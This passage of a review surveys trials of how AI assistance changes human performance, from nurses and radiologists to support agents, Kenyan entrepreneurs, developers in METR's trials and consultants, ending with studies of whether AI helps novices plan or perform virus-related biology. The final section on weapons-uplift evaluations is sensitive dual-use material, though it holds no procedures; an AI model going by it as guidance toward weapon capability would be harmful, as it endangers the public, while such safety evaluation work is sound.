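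The experiment that AI Frontiers presents as evidence about "human experts" tested 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and only 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). It is strong evidence that misleading predictions can harm trainees, but weak evidence about experienced nurses. Tschandl and colleagues offer better evidence that experts are vulnerable too. When they altered the AI's output to favour a random wrong diagnosis, the median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3, and every experience group was susceptible.

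If AI helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong, the average result depends on the mix of cases. Let *e* be the share of cases where the AI is wrong, G the gain when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong:

average effect = (1 − e) × G − e × L

The effect is zero when *e*, the share of test cases with misleading predictions, equals G / (G + L), where G is the percentage improvement with accurate predictions and L is the percentage deterioration with misleading ones. In the nursing experiment, the midpoints of the ranges give a G of about 60 and an L of about 108, so the break-even share is about 36 percent. With the same people and the same AI, the overall result would be a 43 percent improvement if 10 percent of the cases had misleading predictions and the rest had accurate ones, but a 24 percent deterioration if half were misleading. The real cases also included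 predictions between these extremes, so the figures only illustrate how much the choice of cases matters.

In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, the AI was wrong on 16 percent of reviews and people gained on average. By the same formula, they would have lost on average if the AI had been wrong on more than about 37 percent.

A test set with no AI errors can measure only G. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a randomised study in which 121 healthcare providers assessed cases of possible strep throat. The AI improved their predictions, but the researchers had aimed to make its advice correct, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used deliberately difficult cases to measure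 over-reliance as well as accuracy. Such cases are useful for estimating L, but an average over them wouldn't apply to an ordinary clinic. To estimate the AI's overall effect there, researchers need separate estimates of G and L, weighted by how often the AI is wrong in practice.

Measuring L also requires a fair baseline. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an experiment with 69 physicians, physicians were less accurate on cases the AI got wrong even when they didn't see its answer, and these cases may have been harder. The harm from bad advice is therefore the difference between assisted and unassisted accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. Comparing those cases with the ones it got right would exaggerate the harm.

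G and L can also change as people get used to an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the cases it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them. Greater acceptance increases both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. Rejection rates alone aren't enough to tell which effect was larger, although the researchers found no change in patient mortality.

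### Chatbots for physicians and for the public

The image classifiers in these studies gave everyone the same output for a given case, whereas a chatbot's answer also depends on what the user types. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases using ordinary reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95 percent interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

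This trial was published in 2024 and is now out of date as evidence of what AI can do. It also provides little evidence about experienced physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 24 of the 50 participants were residents, and the median time in practice was three years. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

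More recently, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found a benefit for students in a randomised trial. The earlier trial found no such benefit for doctors, but the two trials also differed in medical subject and were published two years apart, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise.

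Evidence that the least experienced clinicians gain most may not apply to people with no medical training. Two of the 12 skin cancer studies included laypeople, but Krakowski and colleagues left them out of the pooled results. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, any source they liked.

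| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, average of the three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with AI | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control condition | No worse than with AI | No worse than with AI |

Access to AI produced no measurable improvement over the sources people would normally use, even though the models alone identified relevant conditions far more often. Testing only the models would not have revealed this, nor would assuming from the skin cancer results that people with the least expertise gain the most.

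Part of the gap arose because the models received the whole scenario when working alone, while participants had to decide which details to pass on and often left some out. Participants also had to pick out the right suggestion from the reply. Physicians know which symptoms matter, which may be one reason they fell less far behind the AI in Goh and colleagues' trial, although the two trials scored answers differently.

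The AI-alone score is also a less realistic alternative for this task than for multiple-choice questions, because a patient has no complete written account of their illness to paste in. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms could narrow the gap without knowing more medicine, but only a trial with real users could measure by how much.

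## Workplace trials and who takes part in them

In a workplace trial, people do their own jobs with or without AI, often for weeks or months. This is more realistic than giving everyone the same test questions, but researchers have less control. Managers may decide who gets the AI first, and workers may refuse to take part if they might not get it.

### Customer support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI built on GPT-3, an early large language model, followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the AI resolved 15 percent more customer problems per hour.

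The 15 percent figure comes from a gradual rollout, not a randomised trial. The company introduced the AI mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose which agents got it and when. Agents who got the AI resolved 2.0 problems per hour before they had it and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Because the first group was already ahead, comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would overstate the AI's effect, giving a gain of 47 percent.

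Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how each agent's results changed after getting the AI with how other agents' results changed over the same months. This method is called difference-in-differences:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + error

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems agent i resolved per hour in month t, and AIᵢₜ is 1 if the agent had the AI that month and 0 if not. αᵢ is the agent's usual rate, δₜ is anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and Xᵢₜ is how long the agent had been in the job. β is the effect of the AI. Including αᵢ and Xᵢₜ lowered the estimated gain from 24 percent to 15 percent, so existing skill and experience were confounders that would have inflated the result if left out.

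This method works only if the agents who got the AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. If managers picked people who were about to improve anyway, the 15 percent estimate is too high. As a check, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the agent's team first got the AI, and the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems per hour. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents. Its results were similar, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the pilot's AI users with every agent who lacked the AI.

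The gains went mainly to weaker agents. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the agents got the AI. The lowest fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour with it. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

One likely reason is that the AI's developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it. Weaker agents got suggestions based on their best colleagues' methods, while the best agents mostly got suggestions that matched what they already did. This resembles the overlap in Kong and colleagues' model. However, top agents may also have accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing something better.

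Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Agents with low customer ratings before the experiment improved most. Agents in the top fifth got lower ratings with the AI, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days.

Regression to the mean shouldn't explain the Alibaba result, because the performance of top agents in the control group would fall just as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to rely on a weaker check: output rose at every skill level after the company introduced the AI, instead of converging.

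Ni and colleagues also suggest a cause of expert losses unrelated to repeated evidence. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the AI spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the chat. Researchers would not have seen this in a laboratory experiment that gave participants one question at a time.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and randomly assigned 322 of them to receive a GPT-4-based assistant they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 got ordinary business guides, so that receiving help alone couldn't explain a difference. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profits three times before the experiment and four times after it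 started.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* detected no average effect. In this published version of the study, owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10 percent worse because of the AI, while the others may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss, since the working paper's interval for the stronger businesses runs from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.38, which includes zero.

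| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | Otis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided who got the AI | Managers | Chance | Chance |
| Main measure | Problems resolved per hour | Speed, ratings and repeat contacts | Revenue and profit |
| Average effect | 15% increase | Faster and better rated, no clear change in repeat contacts | None detected |
| Weakest participants | 36% increase (lowest fifth) | Largest gain in ratings | Nearly 10% loss (lower half) |
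| Strongest participants | No clear change in output, slightly lower quality | Lower ratings, more repeat contacts | Perhaps over 15% gain (upper half) |

Weaker and stronger owners sent the AI similar numbers of messages, asked similar kinds of questions and got similar advice, around 24 suggestions each on average, but they used the advice differently. Among the weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and AI access raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

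Otis and colleagues think the freedom to choose among suggestions explains why their result differs from earlier ones. Suppose an AI gives every owner the same suggestions, half of which would raise profits by 10 percent and half of which would lower them by 10 percent. An owner who acts on one suggestion gains 4 percent on average if they pick a good one 70 percent of the time, but loses 4 percent if they do so only 30 percent of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of owner, the average effect is zero.

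The support agents had much less to choose from. An AI trained on successful chats at the same company gave them suggestions for the message in front of them. An agent who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones could still do well by accepting most of them. The agents also found out within minutes how the customer reacted, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait weeks to learn whether it worked.

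This explanation fits the evidence, but Otis and colleagues developed it after seeing the results. Testing it would take another experiment, such as one that randomly gives some owners the full list of suggestions and others a single suggestion that an adviser has checked.

"Low performer" also means different things in these studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked people who did the same job for the same kind of customer. Otis and colleagues ranked businesses by revenue and profit, which depend on location, money and luck as well as the owner's skill. David Holtz, who worked on the study with Otis, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access". He may be right, but the experiment didn't measure expertise directly. A price cut could also hurt a struggling business more because it has less money to absorb the loss.

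The owners weren't typical Kenyan business owners either. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements and kept only those who completed all three initial surveys. Half were 26 or younger, and just over half had finished college. In the control group, 38 percent already used ChatGPT at least once a week, which may have made the assistant's effect look smaller than it would be among people with no AI.

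### Experienced programmers in early 2025

The trial in which programmers took 19 percent longer with AI used a stricter measure than most studies of programming. Becker and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source software they helped maintain. Each developer listed tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

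Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can increase other measures of output without any more work getting done. A review called *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites trials at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent and novices benefited most. But developers can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as Becker and colleagues point out about measures of this kind. Their own measure was

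change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

On raw averages, developers took 34 percent longer with AI. By chance, the tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Adjusting for those predictions lowered the estimate to 19 percent, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent. This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether AI helps them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in developers' perceptions than in objective measures.

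Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their software very well, and worked on large, complex projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

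Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But the trial had only 16 developers, so comparisons between subgroups are very uncertain. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, notes that trials in which developers bring their own work tend to be this small. Such trials are more realistic, but their small size makes it harder to tell who benefits.

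### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, the research organisation behind the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. In total they worked on more than 800 tasks.

| | Early 2025 | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
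| Change in time with AI | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 2% more to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |

METR describes the second trial's results as "a speedup of -18%" for one group and −4 percent for the other. The minus signs refer to the change in time taken, so AI seems to have made both groups faster. Taking 18 percent less time means getting about 22 percent more done per hour. But the confidence intervals for both groups include zero change.

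The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If large, mature projects caused the original slowdown, AI should have helped the new developers more than the returning ones. In the estimates, it helped the returning developers more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to how much AI helps, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. The lower pay probably put some people off too. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

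Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI would save 10 percent of the time on 50 of them and 50 percent on the other 50, so the average saving is 30 percent. If the developer keeps 40 of the tasks that would benefit most out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 60 is about 17 percent. Researchers who randomise those 60 tasks perfectly can estimate the saving on them correctly, but that estimate will be too low for the developer's work as a whole.

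Dropping tasks after the coin flip is a worse problem, because the two conditions are then no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Suppose each condition has ten tasks, eight short and two long. Without AI, the short ones take 2 hours each and the long ones 10, for an average of 3.6 hours. With AI, they take 1.8 and 5 hours, for an average of 2.44, which is 32 percent less. If the developer drops the two long tasks when AI isn't allowed, the average without AI falls to 2 hours, and AI seems to make the work take 22 percent longer. Adjusting for predicted task length would remove part of this error, but the estimate would still miss the time saved on the long tasks.

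METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI helps. This is plausible, but it depends on developers refusing to work without AI because it saves them time. In the first trial, developers were wrong on average about whether AI saved them time, and some said they liked it because it made the work take less effort. Developers might therefore refuse to give up AI because it makes work more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them faster.

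*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, gives some support to METR's view. It estimated that AI reduced time by 6 percent across all the developers. The reduction was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. So developers may have some idea of which tasks AI helps with, even if they overestimate how much. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals.

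The analysis also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25 percent reduction in time. TFD then made a rough calculation of what the average effect might be if half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have benefited about as much as the best cases in the data. The result was 20 percent. Selection could therefore hide a large effect, but the calculation isn't evidence that the effect is that large, because nobody has data on the missing tasks and developers.

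METR also had trouble measuring time. Some developers ran AI agents on one task while working on another, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each. Others said the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two conditions didn't always produce the same work.

For these reasons, METR is changing its design, but each option has drawbacks. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, but the trial would be less realistic because people wouldn't be working on projects they know. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also stop them from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need a larger sample because developers vary so much in speed. Shorter trials with higher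 pay might persuade more people to go without AI for a while.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents may have used AI for extra work that wasn't worth doing before, so a gain in speed needn't produce an equal gain in value. But self-reports like these were far off in METR's first trial.

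Another approach is to follow a whole company as it takes up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked one group of developers for 28 months. Most didn't use AI at the start. Their company then mandated AI use, and by the end AI tools were writing most of their code. Nobody has to give up AI for a study like this, so the keenest users have no reason to stay out. But a mandate may also lead people to work harder or split their work into smaller changes, so a rise in output couldn't all be credited to AI.

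### Borrowed skill and learned skill

Someone who does better work with AI may have learned something, or the AI may have supplied a skill that disappears when they lose access. A score achieved with AI doesn't show which happened. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tried to separate the two with an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm.

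Researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants at a consulting firm to use ChatGPT or to work without it. Of these, 573 began the experiment and 487 completed it. Each consultant got a short training session and then did two of three data science tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. Consultants in the control group could use Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The tasks were outside the consultants' normal work, and most of the consultants had little or no coding experience. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

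The table shows how many percentage points each group scored below the data scientists' average, based on an earlier version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean and analyse data | 63 | 14 |
| Understanding statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Building a predictive model | 43 | 26 |

ChatGPT closed most of the gap on the first two tasks and less than half of it on the third. Consultants who were already comfortable with coding came within 5 points of the data scientists on the first two tasks. On the coding task, they gained 51 points from ChatGPT, compared with 49 for consultants overall, so the benefit wasn't limited to complete beginners.

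The experiment doesn't establish synergy, though. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong by itself, but they didn't report an AI-alone score on the same scale. A consultant's everyday work may include many tasks that ChatGPT could do without help, and the consultant might add nothing on those.

Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions related to the tasks without using ChatGPT. The researchers found no evidence that the consultants who had used it did better than the control group, as they should have if it had taught them data science. Without a control group, any benefit from practice could have been mistaken for learning from ChatGPT.

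This result means only that the ChatGPT users didn't learn detectably more than the consultants in the control group, who had spent a similar amount of time working through the problems with Google and Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT users may still have learned something, since the control group may have learned a fair amount from doing the work themselves.

Dropout may also have hidden some learning. About 53 percent of the consultants assigned to ChatGPT completed both tasks, compared with 46 percent of the control group. If the weakest people in the control group dropped out, that would have raised the group's average score on the final test. The overall difference in completion was not statistically significant, and the gains on the tasks remained when the researchers allowed for uneven dropout.

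After the experiment, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve, and they overestimated its abilities. A few hours of successful use may therefore improve people's results without improving their skill with AI.

People may learn more from an AI the longer they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied technical failures that left support agents without the AI's suggestions. Agents who had used the AI for several months still finished chats faster than they did before they first got it, while those who had used it for only a month showed little improvement. The benefit appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, as one would expect if they learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

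This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised test. Failures were rare, agents chose how closely to follow the AI, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the customers' problems. But the support agents had months of practice on a job they did every day, while the consultants had a few hours on unfamiliar work, so it's quite possible the agents learned from the AI and the consultants didn't.

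## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

ChatGPT helped consultants do a data scientist's work. The same kind of help would be dangerous if it let an untrained person make a biological weapon. Lack of skill has long been one of the main obstacles to making such weapons, so AI developers and governments want to know how much of the missing skill an AI can supply.

Testing the AI alone can't show whether it helps novices do dangerous biology. In the trial of medical chatbots, people using the models did far worse than the models alone. An AI that knows a lot of biology might be just as hard for a novice to use well.

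Trial results can affect how developers release their models. Anthropic added extra protections to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons. Trials with human participants were still rare then. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers. Only Anthropic had reported a trial, which had 8 to 10 people in each group.

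### Stand-ins for attackers and attacks

Researchers can't recruit the people of most concern, those who want to cause mass deaths, and they can't let anyone carry out an attack to see whether it works. Trials therefore use volunteers in place of attackers, and test questions, written plans or harmless laboratory work in place of making a weapon.

The success rate in a trial could be higher or lower than it would be among real attackers, so it can't be used as an estimate of how many of them would succeed. A student paid by the hour may give up on a problem that a determined attacker would work on for years. But the student may also get a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The difference that AI makes to the success rate is more likely to apply to attackers, but only if AI helps them about as much as it helps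 the volunteers.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To make the 527 volunteers more like the attackers they stood in for, the researchers had each one read a profile of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and write a plan from that person's point of view.

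The researchers also set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. For biology, volunteers needed at least one relevant college course but couldn't have finished a degree in the field. Other trials define "novice" differently, and the definition can change the result. Someone who knows no biology may not know what to ask, while someone close to finishing a degree may need less help.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

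Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based tasks with AI models from mid-2025. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered 206 questions from six test sets, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to use AI or only the internet.

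Novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The odds ratio is large partly because the starting point was so low. A 12-point gain from 50 percent would give an odds ratio of only 1.6. Three of the test sets asked people to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, so random guessing would get a four-statement question completely right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

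AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology design task, on which people scored 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the AI's advantage because nobody had to find the literature. If so, AI may have helped on the other tasks partly by letting people find information faster, and giving the control group better sources might have narrowed the gap.

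AI alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61 and 42 percent. The clearest sign of synergy came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best AI alone scored 21.1 percent. But the trial used only 18 of those questions, so 27.8 percent is five correct answers and 21.1 percent would be about four, which makes the apparent synergy roughly one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found the questions online.

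Most participants tried to check what the AI told them, but they were poor judges of when they were right. When participants said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time with AI and about 35 percent of the time without it.

### Did the novices outperform experts?

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. They scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22 percent for experts, and 41 percent on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31 percent for experts. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, at 33 percent compared with 25 percent for the novices.

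The comparison was uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices with AI had up to 90 minutes. Extra time alone doesn't explain these novices' scores, because novices without AI had the same time limit and scored only 5 percent on the virology test and 10 percent on the human pathogen test. Still, the comparison shows that AI and extra time together can make up for a lot of missing training on questions like these.

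The trial doesn't show how well experts would do with AI. If experts with AI scored 28 percent on the virology test, the same as novices with AI, expertise would add nothing once everyone had AI, and the main danger would be that many more people could do what experts already can. If they scored 50 percent, AI would also be making the most capable people much more capable. The trial's data are compatible with either result. To find out which is true, researchers would have to test novices and experts both with and without AI, and give everyone the same amount of time.

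### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to do physical laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. None of them had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used non-pathogenic substitutes and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous virus. They told participants what to achieve but not how. The staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

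The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The two groups differed by one success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

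The task was so hard that almost everyone failed, which left little room to see a difference between the groups (a floor effect). When the researchers chose the sample size, they expected 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. With only five successes in the control group, the AI group needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

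The 95 percent interval for the success rate with AI reaches only about 13 percent, so most novices would probably fail at this workflow with mid-2025 AI, at least if they had eight weeks and no teacher.

### Looking below the floor

The cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, left more room to see an effect. About 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the other 25 participants after random assignment could have biased that comparison.

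Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with rough assumptions about how large effects are likely to be and updates them with the data. The model accounts for differences in skill between people and assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so data from tasks with more successes help estimate the effects on tasks with few. The researchers estimated that AI would make someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive.

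This analysis is a better guide to the size of the effect than the main outcome because it uses far more of the data. But the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded, and its result depends on the tasks being as closely related as the statistical model assumes. The result suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely for these AI models and users.

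Partial progress also favored the AI group. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group for 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a separate analysis of how far people got on each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. People who got further wouldn't necessarily have gone on to finish.

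The trial gives little evidence about which novices gain most from AI. Too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, so the researchers compared subgroups only on cell culture. They found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the AI's effect, but the interval was wide. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the AI's effect on the odds of success could have shrunk by as much as two thirds or grown by as much as a third. The participants also had similarly little experience, which makes any effect of experience harder to detect.

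### Why the two trials differ

| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions, design and programming | Hands-on laboratory work |
| Novices | 10 people, mostly from outside science, and 47 with science or engineering backgrounds | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, about half in biological sciences |
| Preparation for using AI | Some had evaluated AI models before | Four hours of training for everyone |
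| Time | Up to 1.5 hours for most questions, 13 hours for the longest task | 39 four-hour sessions |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | Completing all three core tasks |
| Result without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

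The trials differed in their scoring as well as in their tasks. A wrong answer in the computer trial affected only the score for that question, while failing one task in the laboratory meant missing the main outcome, however well the others went. Some of the novices in the computer trial may also have been fairly skilled with AI.

Uplift can be small even when a task involves no physical work. The virology design task took place entirely at a computer, yet AI gave no clear benefit once everyone had the key paper.

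The results are also closer than "four times as accurate" and "no significant difference" suggest. If we convert the computer trial's odds ratio into a ratio of success rates, its interval starts at about 2.4, just below the laboratory trial's pooled upper limit of 2.62. AI probably did help more in the computer trial, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the tasks, the people or the scoring.

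### Later trials in 2026

Gupta and colleagues had 139 volunteers plan a biological attack with either an AI or an ordinary search engine. The next day, some of the search-engine users revised their plans with the AI. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers found no "material uplift" in biology but did find it for radiological weapons, and Amazon strengthened the model's safeguards before releasing it more widely.

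AI counted as giving material uplift only if, on at least one measure, it produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the rating scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. This strict test guards against false alarms but makes missed dangers more likely. For example, an AI that greatly helped people write new plans but didn't help them revise existing ones would not count as giving material uplift.

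A much smaller trial reached a conclusion that its design couldn't support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 novices used either Reflection's Beam model or another company's Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The report concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure whether either model helped novices more than the internet alone. It could only compare the two models, and even that comparison was very uncertain because there were only 20 participants and one result was extreme.

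Other developers have moved on to testing people with more training. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for its Claude Mythos Preview model describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical errors |
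|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, so the AI helped even people with PhDs. But there was no sign of synergy, since the AI did about as well alone. Nobody wrote a protocol without critical errors, and even a perfect one would be difficult to carry out in a laboratory.

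AI models have also improved since mid-2025. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent by itself on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice what novices scored with mid-2025 AI. The earlier estimates of uplift are therefore out of date, although the laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that novices' practical results have improved as much.

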